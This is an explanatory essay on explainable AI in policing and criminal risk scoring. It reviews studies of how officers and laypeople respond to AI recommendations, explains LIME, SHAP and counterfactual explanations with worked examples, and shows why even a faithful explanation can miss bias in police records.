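### Officers trust advice that matches their own

*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which officers named explainability as a desirable quality in AI, and crime analysts said they would adopt a system only if it justified its output. But users who want explanations do not necessarily respond to them.

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested how 124 Dutch police officers responded to AI recommendations. Each officer read up to three short scenarios, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose one of two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. The researchers had learned from interviews which place most officers would favour. For example, police expect cash machine robbers to escape by motorway in fast cars, so most would favour a position near the motorway. A mock AI system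 recommended either the expected place or the unexpected one at random, sometimes with a reason, such as that robbers often flee along the motorway.

After each recommendation, the officers rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. The averages across 294 completed scenarios were:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that went against police judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice that matched police judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

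Officers trusted advice significantly more when it matched their own judgment, and the more they trusted advice, the more likely they were to follow it. Explanations had no statistically significant effect. They may have helped a little when the advice was unwelcome, and a larger study might detect this, but Selten and colleagues doubt that such a small effect would matter much in practice.

This is evidence against the simple version of the critics' claim, that giving officers a reason makes them defer to the software. It also weakens a common defence of these tools, that officers will catch the software's mistakes. Officers may catch mistakes that surprise them, but if the software sends them to a neighbourhood they already consider criminal, they are likely to agree, whether or not the records behind the advice are biased. If designers remove the bias and the software then sends officers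 somewhere they consider quiet, they may ignore the advice however well it is explained.

The explanations in this experiment were single sentences that the researchers wrote with help from police. They were easier to follow than the output of most explanation software, so their failure suggests that software explanations would fail too. But the researchers did not set either place as the correct choice, so nobody can say whether an officer who rejected unexpected advice was being stubborn or sensible.

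Laypeople may be easier to persuade. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people were more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations when they came with explanations, even when the recommendations were wrong. The people and the AI together still did better than the AI alone. Most participants in online experiments lack anything like the experience that gives a police officer his own ideas about where burglars go.

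### Knowing when the software is wrong

A useful explanation would make people trust good advice more and bad advice less, which researchers call appropriate trust. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, looked for this effect in 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 laypeople. They used retired officers because serving ones were reluctant to take part during the debate over the EU's new AI law.

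In each of eight rounds, the participants read investigation notes, picked a hotspot to send a patrol to, saw which one an AI assistant recommended and made a final choice. Some got no explanation, and others got one in text, graphics or both. The assistant was imaginary, so the researchers wrote its explanations from a template, giving percentages for factors such as past crimes and geography.

No format improved appropriate trust in either group. On average, the officers chose the correct hotspot in four of eight rounds and the laypeople in three.

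Officers who saw text and graphics together reported an average trust of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. Critics of explanations would predict more trust without better decisions, but there were only 12 officers, about three for each of the four formats, and the paper reports no significance test of the difference. In the much larger group of laypeople, the format had no detectable effect on trust, although they found graphics, with or without text, more useful than no explanation.

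The failure to improve appropriate trust is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody can know which of several hotspots is the right one to patrol, so the researchers fixed the correct answers in advance. They also classed the assistant as highly trustworthy in four rounds and less so in the other four, according to how much data it had on the area, but they made it right in only two rounds of each group. Even a participant who judged the quality of its data perfectly could not have told correct advice from incorrect. Mehrotra and colleagues also ran a fairer test, checking whether people relied on the assistant when it was at least as trustworthy as they were, and explanations did not help there either.

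The participants' comments suggest how explanations can go wrong. Twelve laypeople said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the recommendation because checking it was too much work. Another layperson was impressed by a link with the weather, which came from the researchers' template. Half the officers wrote that they had done their own reasoning before looking at the assistant's recommendation, much like the officers Selten and colleagues tested. One retired officer, who saw no explanations and had been unimpressed by such systems beforehand, wrote that "you cannot train a system to do policing", and a chart would probably not have changed that officer's mind.

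Explanations that warn users about a tool's bias may do better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people made parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus information about its bias. The information about bias made their decisions fairer. Users given a list of factors have to work out for themselves how far to rely on the advice, which a warning about bias states directly. However, the researchers simulated the warnings with a random number generator. A real parole board would first need a way to produce accurate warnings.

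### Explaining SKALA to police analysts

Both Dutch experiments used mock systems. Beer, Mindlin and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing*, presented an explanation program to people who worked with real forecasts from SKALA in North Rhine-Westphalia. Analysts in the regional police authorities evaluate each week's forecasts before passing them on for patrol officers to use. Neither the analysts nor the officers receive an automatically generated explanation.

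In early 2025, one of the researchers watched four analysts in three police departments work with the week's forecasts. A few weeks later, the analysts tried the program, which let them select a residential area on a map and ask preset questions, such as which facts had influenced the forecast most or what would have changed it.

The answers came from a substitute model. Compliance rules denied the researchers access to SKALA's own random forest, so they trained the substitute to reproduce the labels SKALA had given to quarters in the past. They cut the 120 features to the ten most strongly associated with those labels. In some regions the substitute found only 25 per cent of the quarters that SKALA had marked, although about 63 per cent of its own choices matched SKALA's. In others it found 51 per cent, but only 22 per cent of its choices matched. An analyst who asked why SKALA had marked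 a quarter could therefore get reasons from a model that would have left it unmarked. Beer and colleagues consider the substitute good enough for studying how police receive explanations, but it would not be good enough for a program in daily use.

The analysts' main problem was that the model's reasons were unlike the ones they considered themselves, and a perfect copy of the model would probably not have solved it. The ten features were mostly statistical summaries, such as the number of offences within a certain distance and period or the average time between them. The analysts were interested in the season, the type of offence or the nearest motorway. One gave an example of an understandable reason: people in a neighbourhood have little money, cannot afford watches and so don't get burgled. Another could not connect what the program showed with their own idea of how SKALA made its forecasts.

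It is risky to supply a story like the one about the watches, though it is reasonable to want one. A count of recent offences contains no information about watches, so somebody would have to make up the link between the count and the residents' possessions. Analysts might find the story persuasive whether or not it was true, especially if it fitted what they already believed. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”* warns that language models could make this worse by adding fluent reasons that do not reflect the underlying model.

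In one respect, the program weakened SKALA's authority. SKALA's team normally deals with the incomplete evidence and passes on only the result, a marked quarter. Sociologists call this uncertainty absorption, where one office takes responsibility for a doubtful judgement so that the next can get on with its work. When the analysts saw the evidence behind the marks, they also saw how uncertain the forecasts were. That might lead to more careful policing, but only if the organisation decides who should act on the doubts. Beer and colleagues cite research on Dutch intelligence officers who were assigned to interpret an opaque model's forecasts for their colleagues and eventually replaced those forecasts with their own.

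The analysts generally liked the program. Two said it had improved their understanding of the model, and some thought it would help newcomers. They also valued information that had little to do with the model's reasoning, such as crime counts and social data they had not been able to see before. One wanted to know why SKALA had not marked a particular area. Three said they would still have to ask SKALA's team when they did not understand something.

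Only four analysts tried the prototype, so the study cannot show how police in general would react. Several of the paper's authors work for the office that develops SKALA. The researchers also did not measure whether the explanations changed any decision about where to send patrols.

### Explanations for lawyers, auditors and the people scored

Defenders of explainability can object that these experiments mostly gave explanations to police, or to laypeople playing police, while the ethical case is mainly about the people these tools affect. A patrol officer has a few minutes and no particular reason to look for faults in advice he agrees with. A defence lawyer has more time and a client who wants her to find a fault, so she might notice a mistake in the same list of factors that an officer skims.

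The Dutch findings even support this reply. If people accept whatever fits their existing view, an explanation will do the most good when given to someone with a motive to doubt the score, but police forces tend to show it to the person least likely to doubt it.

Auditors also have reason to look for faults. In *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh say that explanation methods can help identify bias in automated decisions, but that existing research does too little to establish whether the bias comes from the system or from inequalities in society. Auditors need to know which it is, because they can ask the designers to correct a badly chosen input, but if the model accurately reflects unequal policing, correcting the software will not change the policing.

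*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports two experiments in which explanations increased citizens' trust in such systems, which include chatbots that deal with the public. Defenders can welcome this as a sign that giving reasons improves relations between police and citizens. Critics will find it alarming, because people can come to trust a system more even if it is no more trustworthy. A man on probation, who never asked for a risk score, may also be much harder to reassure than someone who chose to consult a police chatbot.

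The defenders' reply is sound, but it mainly shows that researchers have tested the wrong people. None of the experiments described here gave explanations of risk scores to practising lawyers, judges or auditors, or to people who had been scored themselves. Researchers could do so without much difficulty by giving defence lawyers case files, some with planted errors, showing half the lawyers the grounds for each score, and counting the errors each half found. For now, the case for explaining a score to the person it describes depends on the argument from contestation, which does not require that person to trust the score more. Police forces have less justification for treating an explanation on an officer's screen as a safeguard, since the experiments with officers give little reason to think it works as one.

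Better evidence about lawyers would not satisfy people who reject risk scoring altogether. A lawyer who gets a false conviction removed corrects one score, but the state will go on scoring her other clients. Ziosi and Pruss describe how prison abolitionists distinguish between reforms that keep the present system running and reforms that shift resources from policing to communities. On that view, requiring explanations could be a step backwards if it makes scores easier to defend. But while scoring continues, even people who want to end it have reason to want each person scored to see what is on the form.

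## How explanations of a risk score are computed, and how closely they match the model

A false explanation is of little use to a prisoner or his lawyer. If a second program is needed to explain a random forest's score, the lawyer needs to know what that program does and how far to trust its explanation.

### Imitating the model around one person

Suppose a random forest gives a 24-year-old man with three prior arrests a 62 per cent chance of being rearrested. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that can explain this figure without looking inside the forest. It works as follows:

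1. The software makes up a large number of people who resemble him, varying their ages, arrests and other details at random.
2. It runs the forest on each of them and records the probabilities.
3. It gives more weight to the made-up people who are most like him.
4. It fits a simple weighted sum to the forest's answers, usually with only a few inputs.
5. It presents the weights in that sum as the explanation.

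Each further arrest might add 6 percentage points to his predicted chance of rearrest, and each extra year of age might take off 2. These weights hold only for people much like him. If he had ten arrests, the sum would be 104 per cent. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses ways to keep the sum between 0 and 100 per cent, but they all make the weights harder to interpret, because a weight no longer corresponds to a fixed change in probability.

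A forest's predictions also tend to move in steps. It might treat three and four arrests alike, then raise the probability sharply at five. LIME would approximate this with a fixed increase per arrest, wrongly implying that the fourth arrest raises the probability. In *Statistical Crime Linkage*, Judd, Tansell and colleagues (2025) considered this sort of behaviour when comparing models for identifying romance frauds with the same culprit. One of their tests of explainability was whether small changes in a model's inputs led to correspondingly small changes in its output.

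LIME generates hypothetical people at random, so a second run can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. A lawyer who receives a LIME explanation should ask for several runs and be wary of any factor that appears in only some of them.

### Sharing out the points

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a prize among players who won it together. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and the risk score as the prize.

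Say the average person scores 30. If the software knows only a man's age, it expects him to score 40. If it knows only his prior arrests, it expects 50. With both, the score is 70, which is 40 points above average. The amount that age adds depends on whether the software learns it before or after the arrests, so SHAP takes the average:

| | Age adds | Prior arrests add |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 10 | 30 |
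| Arrests first | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 15 | 25 |

Age gets 15 points and prior arrests get 25, which together make up the 40-point rise. For any number of inputs, the share of input *i* is:

share of *i* = sum over every set S that excludes *i* of: |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S with *i*) − v(S)]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and v(S) is the software's expected score given only those inputs. The factorial term is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. With two inputs, each order counts for half, so age's contribution is ½ × (40 − 30) + ½ × (70 − 50) = 15.

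The shares that SHAP assigns to the inputs always add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) points out that LIME does not guarantee this. Lundberg and Lee also proved that only one way of dividing the score has this property along with two others: an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

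Even so, the shares are easy to misread. If the model ignored the man's arrests, he would score 40, not the 45 he would calculate by subtracting their 25-point share from 70. Ten of his points come from the combination of youth and arrests, and SHAP splits those between the two inputs, so the arrests' share includes only some of them. The 40 is the expected score for someone of his age whose record is unknown. With no arrests at all, he would probably score lower.

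The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten inputs form 1,024 sets, and the 120 features in SKALA's forest would form more than a trillion trillion trillion, so in practice the software has to estimate the shares. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the general-purpose shortcuts assume that the inputs are independent and that the model is linear. A faster version exists for models built from decision trees.

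### Asking what would change the score

A counterfactual explanation has the form "with two fewer arrests, the score would be medium". The software searches for a small change to the person's record that would move them into another band, then runs the model on the altered record to confirm the result. For example, if the high band starts at 60, a man with three arrests and a score of 70 might score 64 with two arrests and 57 with one.

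Anyone who can run the model can confirm that such a statement is exactly true. But it describes only one of many possible changes. The man's score might also fall to medium if he were six years older, which wouldn't help him to know. If two of the arrests are his brother's, the statement about arrests is the one he needs. His lawyer should therefore ask for several counterfactuals, especially the one that shows his score with the disputed information corrected.

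Glenn Rodríguez needed that kind of counterfactual for the disputed answer on his COMPAS form. According to Rudin and colleagues, he noticed the answer only after the parole board had denied him parole.

### Mistakes that explanations can catch

The COMPAS questionnaire asks whether the defendant's mother was ever arrested, and a defendant might reasonably wonder whether her arrest counted against him. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant (formerly Northpointe), the company behind COMPAS, objected that most of the 137 items help assess a person's needs and are not used to predict risk. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of them. A typing error is therefore less likely to affect the violence score than to appear somewhere in the questionnaire. If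 one answer in a hundred were wrong, about a quarter of violence scores would include a mistake. With an attribution, each defendant could have seen which of his answers affected his score, and objected if his mother's arrest was among them.

A judge can also use a list of inputs to see what the score leaves out. The COMPAS score does not depend on how serious the current charge is. One defendant in Broward County was charged with kidnapping but received the lowest possible score because he had no earlier record. Judges are supposed to weigh the current charge themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

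Data-entry errors may be the easiest problem to catch. Rudin and colleagues found defendants with long records and low scores. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, but scored 1 out of 10 for violence. According to the documentation, only age and age at first arrest can lower the score, so good answers elsewhere could not have offset this record. Rudin and colleagues suspect that staff entered it wrongly or left it out. A clerk who saw an attribution giving the man's history of violence no points would have known where to look.

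An explanation can expose a mistake only if someone reads it. A defendant will dispute a mistake that raises his score but has reason to keep quiet about one that lowers it. In California, a man with a long record was released before trial after someone entered too low a number into a very simple scoring system, and he murdered a bystander. A prosecutor or judge who had checked that number against the man's file could have caught the mistake.

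Proxies for race are harder to find. An attribution might show that a man's postcode added 12 points to his score, but only someone who knows the city will realise that the postcode also indicates his race. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) looked for proxies more directly by training a readable model to copy an opaque tool's scores, with race as an input, to see whether the tool behaved as if it used race. They trained a second readable model to predict the same people's recorded outcomes, then compared the two models.

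Chicago's Strategic Subject List was a good test because the police had released data with 16 facts about each person and said that the list used only eight of them. The copy relied on those eight and gave no weight to the others, which included race and sex. This is good evidence that the police described the inputs truthfully, but it does not show that the eight inputs were free of racial bias, since arrest records can also reflect race.

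### Two explanations of the same COMPAS scores

ProPublica's regression was in effect a post hoc explanation of COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues think the regression gave race a large weight because it handled age too crudely.

They estimate that age affects the violence score even more unevenly than the general score, with a year counting about eight times as much at 20 as at 50. ProPublica had sorted defendants into three broad age groups and treated everyone in a group as the same age. Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger than white ones, so within a group they would tend to have higher scores because of their age, and that difference could appear in the regression as an effect of race.

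Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the effect of age from the COMPAS general score and found that a defendant's race did little to help predict the remainder. A random forest's typical error was 0.533 without race and 0.524 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, apart from race's links with age and criminal history. This does not affect the gap in false-positive rates that ProPublica found.

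Rudin and colleagues' own reconstruction also had gaps, because they lacked some of the questionnaire answers. The company replied that the formula in its guide was only an informal description and that the guide was not the place to discuss how it transforms variables such as age. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that they were right about age. The company also told them that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges, and when they repeated the analysis with arrests, the link with criminal history became somewhat clearer. Both teams had worked carefully from public records but reached opposite conclusions about race. The company could have settled the disagreement by publishing its weights.

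### When inputs carry the same information

Correlated inputs are also a problem for Shapley shares. Suppose a model uses a man's age, postcode, school and previous address. The last three usually match, because most people in his district grew up there. Whichever of the three is added first identifies his district and raises the expected score by 18, and the other two then add nothing. Each of the three comes before the other two in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a share of 6.

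If age gets 10 points, it will top the list, even though the district raised the score most, because the district's 18 points are split among three inputs. If most of the district's residents are black, a reader could easily miss a proxy for race. An auditor can solve the problem by treating the three inputs as one, which then gets all 18 points, but she has to suspect a connection first. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that when race is left out of a model, any racial bias remains, spread across the inputs correlated with race, where it is harder to find and correct.

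The shares would be the same even if the model used only the postcode and ignored the school and the previous address, because the software in this example estimates missing inputs from the known ones. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) defines the shares this way, using the expected score given the facts known so far. Software that assumes independent inputs would correctly give the unused school no points. But it has to run the model on implausible people, such as a 19-year-old who has served ten years in prison, and the model's scores for them may be meaningless.

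### Methods that disagree about homicide in Belém

Different methods can also explain the same prediction differently. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports a study in which practitioners compared such explanations, including LIME and SHAP explanations for defendants in the COMPAS data. In 68 per cent of responses, they judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

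The COMPAS data are not ideal for this test. One of the inputs was whether the defendant had reoffended within two years, which no court could know at the time of scoring. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) also finds that datasets of this kind can contain many measurement errors and biases. But both methods were explaining the same prediction, so flaws in the data do not account for their disagreement.

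There is less evidence about explanations of crime forecasts. *Artificial Intelligence in Crime Prediction* (Ersoz, Ersoz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 142 studies and found that the use of explanation methods was still underdeveloped. One of the more detailed tests is *Black Box Model Explanations and the Expectation of Human Interpretation* (Ribeiro Filho, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022). It studied a random forest that predicts whether a neighbourhood in Belém, a Brazilian city of 1.3 million people, will have a homicide the following month. The model uses the month and the numbers of 34 kinds of crime in the neighbourhood, and its predictions are right about three-quarters of the time.

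Six methods, including SHAP but not LIME, ranked the 35 inputs by importance. No two rankings had a correlation above 0.4, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and one pair's was −0.4. Six specialists from the state's security services, including police officers and statisticians, also ranked the ten inputs they thought most closely related to homicide. The specialists agreed no better, with an average correlation of 0.04, although two pairs gave very similar rankings.

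The correlations probably make the methods look worse than they are. Five of the six ranked threats first, and four had the same top three: threats, assault and bodily injury. Much of the disagreement was further down the list, where inputs may matter so little that their order is nearly arbitrary. When a method gave two inputs the same importance, the researchers ranked them alphabetically.

Some of the disagreement also arises because the methods measure different things. Eli5 scrambles the numbers for one crime and measures how much worse the existing forest does. Lofo removes those numbers and trains a new forest. If threats and assaults tend to rise together, the new forest can use assaults to make up for the missing threats, so threats will seem less important. This may be why Lofo ranked them only sixth. Eli5 is more useful to a police chief who wants to know what the current model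 relies on, and Lofo to one who is deciding whether to stop collecting a type of data.

Ribeiro Filho and colleagues also report that the methods met 75 per cent of the specialists' expectations, meaning that 12 of the 16 inputs the specialists picked between them were in at least one method's top ten. But the methods' top tens covered 21 of the 35 inputs, so 16 inputs picked at random would have produced nine or ten matches on average. The four inputs that only the specialists chose were rape, rape of a vulnerable person, physical aggression and marital conflict. The specialists may be right that these crimes lead to homicide, even if they have little effect on the forest's predictions.

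### Explaining crime forecasts in Hull

*Geo-SMILE* (Mohammadi and Aslansefat, November 2026) reported more encouraging results from Hull, in northern England. Its model uses boosted trees to forecast next month's recorded street crime in each of 168 small areas. The model uses each area's location and 30 other facts about it, such as recent crime, census figures, and nearby roads and buildings. On test months from January 2026 onward, its forecasts were wrong by an average of 4.83 crimes per area per month.

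Their method builds on LIME. It replaces a random selection of the 30 facts with typical values, 4,000 times, and fits a weighted sum to the model's forecasts. To explain the role of location, it moves a few areas at a time to other places on the map without changing anything else about them.

Mohammadi and Aslansefat tested how closely the weighted sums matched the model on combinations they had kept out of the fitting. The sums accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the model's forecasts, both for the 30 facts and for location. These forecasts were averages over all the areas, so an officer cannot assume that the explanation for one particular area is equally close. They had also screened ten models, partly on how well a weighted sum could reproduce them. A weighted sum could not capture how two of the neural networks responded to the 30 facts, so a force that used either network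 would get a much worse explanation.

The explanations were stable. When the researchers added a real neighbouring area on one side of the city, the three most important facts stayed the same, and at least 19 of the 20 areas where location mattered most stayed in the top 20. Five runs with different random draws gave similar weights.

To check the results against human knowledge, the researchers had asked one crime expert to choose, in advance, the ten facts most relevant to next month's crime. Seven of these were in the method's top ten, compared with the three or four expected by chance. The expert had also marked parts of the city, covering 58 of the 168 areas, as especially informative about crime. These parts included 16 of the 20 areas where the model was most sensitive to location, compared with about seven expected by chance. Across all 168 areas the agreement was much weaker, with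 an AUC of 0.60, not far above the 0.50 expected by chance.

The model forecast equally well without the coordinates, so the map of sensitive areas describes a part of the model that did not improve its accuracy. This makes the results about location less important. Agreement with an expert is a poor test of whether an explanation matches the model, because the expert knows about crime in Hull, not what the boosted trees compute. If the model had learned something false, a faithful explanation should look wrong to the expert. Officers readily accept advice that matches their own judgement, so a plausible explanation might make such an error harder to notice.

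### How close an explanation needs to be

Rudin argues that no explanation of an opaque model can match it everywhere, because one that did would be equivalent to the model and the court could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and a prisoner cannot tell whether he is that person.

Someone with access to the model could check this by comparing the stand-in's score for him with the real one. Even if the scores matched, the stand-in might have based its score on different factors. Most models of rearrest do not use race as an input, but they use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A stand-in that used race could therefore predict many of the same scores. In Rudin's example, its explanation would be "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", which would misstate how the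 model calculated the score.

The argument is strongest against a surrogate that approximates the whole model. A counterfactual can be exactly right about one person, and exact Shapley shares add up to that person's score, but both leave out a lot. For example, shares of 15 points for age and 25 for arrests don't show that ten of those points came from the combination of the two. Rudin also objects to explanations that omit too much, and suggests calling most explanations summaries or trends, which would be more accurate labels for what a court usually receives.

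An auditor can tolerate more error than a prisoner can, because she is looking for things to investigate. Tan and colleagues' copy of the Chicago list was typically off by about 17 points on a 500-point scale, yet it still separated the eight facts the list used from the eight it did not. Their copies of COMPAS were much less accurate, typically off by about two points on a ten-point scale, whichever kind of model they tried.

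The researchers used the copy's errors to investigate why it matched COMPAS poorly. They reasoned that if the copy and the model of actual reoffending tended to make their largest errors on the same people, both probably lacked information that COMPAS used and that helped predict reoffending. The two sets of errors had a small but clear correlation, between 0.10 and 0.13. Adding 3,000 people to the data barely improved the copy, so the problem was more likely missing questionnaire answers than too few cases.

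The missing answers also make the copy's other findings less certain. The copy suggested that COMPAS rated women as riskier, and men as less risky, than their recorded reoffending justified. Rudin and colleagues object that when a copy lacks some inputs, their effects will be attributed to the inputs it has. If women and men answered the missing questions differently, the effect of those answers could appear in the copy as an effect of sex. An auditor could settle this by running the real software on pairs of records that differ only in sex. Such direct tests also matter because a model's developer can make explanation methods produce misleading results. A prisoner usually cannot run such a test, and if the explanation he receives is wrong, he may spend his hearing disputing something that had no effect on his score.

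## Why a faithful explanation can miss bias in police records

An explanation can describe a model exactly without revealing that the police records it uses are biased. Many offences go unrecorded, and police may miss more of them in some neighbourhoods than in others. The explanation describes how the model turns records into a forecast, so it contains no information about unrecorded offences.

### Two worlds with the same records

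For any area and period:

R = N × s

The number of crimes police record, *R*, equals the number of offences people commit, *N*, multiplied by the share of those offences that police record, *s*. The police know *R* but not *N* or *s*, and many pairs of *N* and *s* give the same *R*. Thirty recorded burglaries could mean 100 burglaries and a recording rate of 30 per cent, or 50 burglaries and a rate of 60 per cent.

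Suppose a city has two areas, A and B, and nobody knows which of two worlds it is in:

| | Offences | Share recorded | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world, area A | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| First world, area B | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Second world, area A | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Second world, area B | 200 | 30% | 60 |

The records are the same in both worlds, so the same training method produces the same forecasting model. It forecasts 30 crimes for A and 60 for B. The average is 45, so the Shapley method, which divides the gap between a forecast and the average among the inputs, gives −15 for being in area A and +15 for being in area B. Those figures describe the model exactly in both worlds, but the records are biased only in the first. There, B seems to have twice as much crime as A because police record twice the share of its offences. In the second world, B actually has twice as much crime,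 so a chief has a good reason to send it twice as many patrols.

A better explanation method would not help. If *D* is the data, *T* the training method and *E* the explanation method, then:

explanation = E(T(D), D)

Since *D* is the same in both worlds, anything calculated from it is the same too, including LIME explanations, counterfactuals and the output of any future method. This also applies to interpretable models, because a table with the entries "A: 30, B: 60" is equally readable and accurate in both worlds.

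Adding an input, such as the hours officers spend in each area, would not by itself show whether B has more crime or just more patrols recording it. If B gets twice the patrol hours, the attribution might give the 15 points to patrols. That could happen because patrols are producing the records, but also because the police may patrol B more in response to more crime. The attribution would still give an auditor something to investigate.

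An outcome audit can fail in the same way. Joshi and colleagues describe how researchers usually test a crime model by comparing its forecasts with the crimes observed in a later period. In practice, those are recorded crimes. If recording rates stay the same next year, the forecasts of 30 and 60 will come true in both worlds, and the tool will pass. Judging tools by their results therefore has the same problem as judging them by their explanations, unless the results come from a source other than police records.

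### What determines the share recorded

For a reported incident, *s* is the share of offences that people report multiplied by the share of those reports that police accept and record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives an example from Kensington, where middle-class residents tended to report crimes and police tended to record them. Police often rejected reports from white working-class residents, and people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes, so both groups would look safer in the data than they were. The paper still combines the two stages into a single rate because separate figures are almost impossible to get from a local force.

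The share of crimes that police record can also change while crime stays the same. If residents come to trust the police more, they may report more burglaries, and a model trained on the new records will forecast a rise in burglary. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of policies in Bolivia, avoids this mistake by counting offences and formal reports separately. A police force can't do the same because it has only the reports, whereas the simulation generates the offences itself.

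For discovered incidents, *s* depends mostly on where officers look. As a result, the areas an algorithm ranks highest for crime may simply be those with the most police, as the University of Texas at Austin's *How Bias Sneaks into Big-Data Policing* warns.

### Records from unlawful policing

Sometimes the police distort the records deliberately. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes a survey in which more than a hundred retired New York captains and more senior officers said that pressure to show falling crime had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. Some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints. Some officers planted drugs on innocent people or falsified records to meet arrest quotas. The same police force was therefore hiding serious crimes while inventing minor ones. An invented crime adds a record without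 an offence, so the equation needs another term for false records, which makes *N* even harder to estimate from *R*.

Richardson and her colleagues identified 13 American police forces that had used or developed predictive tools around the time that investigators or courts found the forces engaged in corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. In nine, records from the period of misconduct were available to the tools, and in the other four the evidence was inconclusive.

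The strongest case was Chicago, where most of the inputs to the Strategic Subject List came from arrest records. A civil liberties report had found that many of the city's street stops were unlawful and that police disproportionately stopped black residents. The list had scores for 56 per cent of Chicago's black men under 30. In New Orleans, federal investigators compared the racial disparity in arrests of young people with national figures and concluded that differences in offending could not plausibly explain all of the disparity. The city later gave the data company Palantir police reports, calls for service and officers' notes on people they had stopped. Richardson and colleagues found no indication that anyone had corrected the records first.

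This research shows that the tools could have used biased records, and that in Chicago they very probably did. It does not show how much those records changed any forecast. To measure that, researchers need an estimate of offending that does not come from the police.

### The same arrests, different offending

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, made such an estimate for four person-based tools. They started from the same equation, rearranged for arrests:

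offences = arrests / arrest rate

If police make an arrest for 2 per cent of one group's drug offences and 4 per cent of another's, two arrests represent about 100 offences in the first group and 50 in the second. A tool that counts arrests will treat two arrests the same in either group.

The researchers used court records of 10,000 people in Harris County, Texas, to calculate each person's score on all four tools. They first compared black and white people of the same sex and similar age who had similar arrest records. Then they estimated how many offences had not led to an arrest, using a national survey of people's own offending for drugs and drink-driving, and a national survey of victims for violence and property crime. They distributed these offences at random within each demographic group, giving more to people with more arrests, and compared black and white people with similar totals.

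The table shows how much higher the black group's average score was, as a percentage of each tool's range:

| Tool | Similar arrests | Similar estimated offending |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3, a British reconviction scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia's pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The larger gap is a little over a third of a point on the first tool's six-point scale. It arises because white people tend to have fewer arrests than black people with the same estimated offending, and so get lower scores.

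All four formulas are public. A defendant could work out his Public Safety Assessment score by hand, adding, for example, one point for an earlier misdemeanour conviction and two for an earlier prison sentence, but the calculation would not show the gap. An audit that compared people with similar arrests would have found almost no bias in the tools.

The exact figures are much less certain than the direction. Nobody observed the extra offences, the surveys cover the whole country rather than Harris County specifically, and people may lie about their own crimes. Zilka and colleagues varied their assumptions about who had committed the unseen offences, and the gap between black and white people persisted under every assumption they tried. They consider their results for Hispanic people unreliable because those results changed so much with the assumptions.

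### Victims' reports in Bogotá

Companies that sell place-based tools have an answer to much of this. PredPol said it did not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. HunchLab's makers said their tool forecast property and violent crime from victims' reports. If the data come from these reports, officers cannot add to an area's total simply by searching more people there.

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) uses a survey that asked about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. Between 13 and 33 per cent of victims had done so, depending on the district. In Usaquén, 180 of every 1,000 residents had been victims, but only 13 per cent of those had reported it, which gives about 23 reports. Kennedy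 had fewer victims per 1,000 residents (130) but more reports (about 36), so police records would wrongly rank it above Usaquén for crime.

The researchers then simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the remaining crimes. Each day the model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest forecasts as hotspots. Usaquén got about a fifth as many hotspots as its true level of crime warranted, while Kennedy got about a quarter more than warranted. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hotspot.

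A simple moving average of past crimes gave similar results, so a readable model would not have prevented the errors. An explanation of either model would have correctly attributed Usaquén's low forecasts to its low number of recent crimes.

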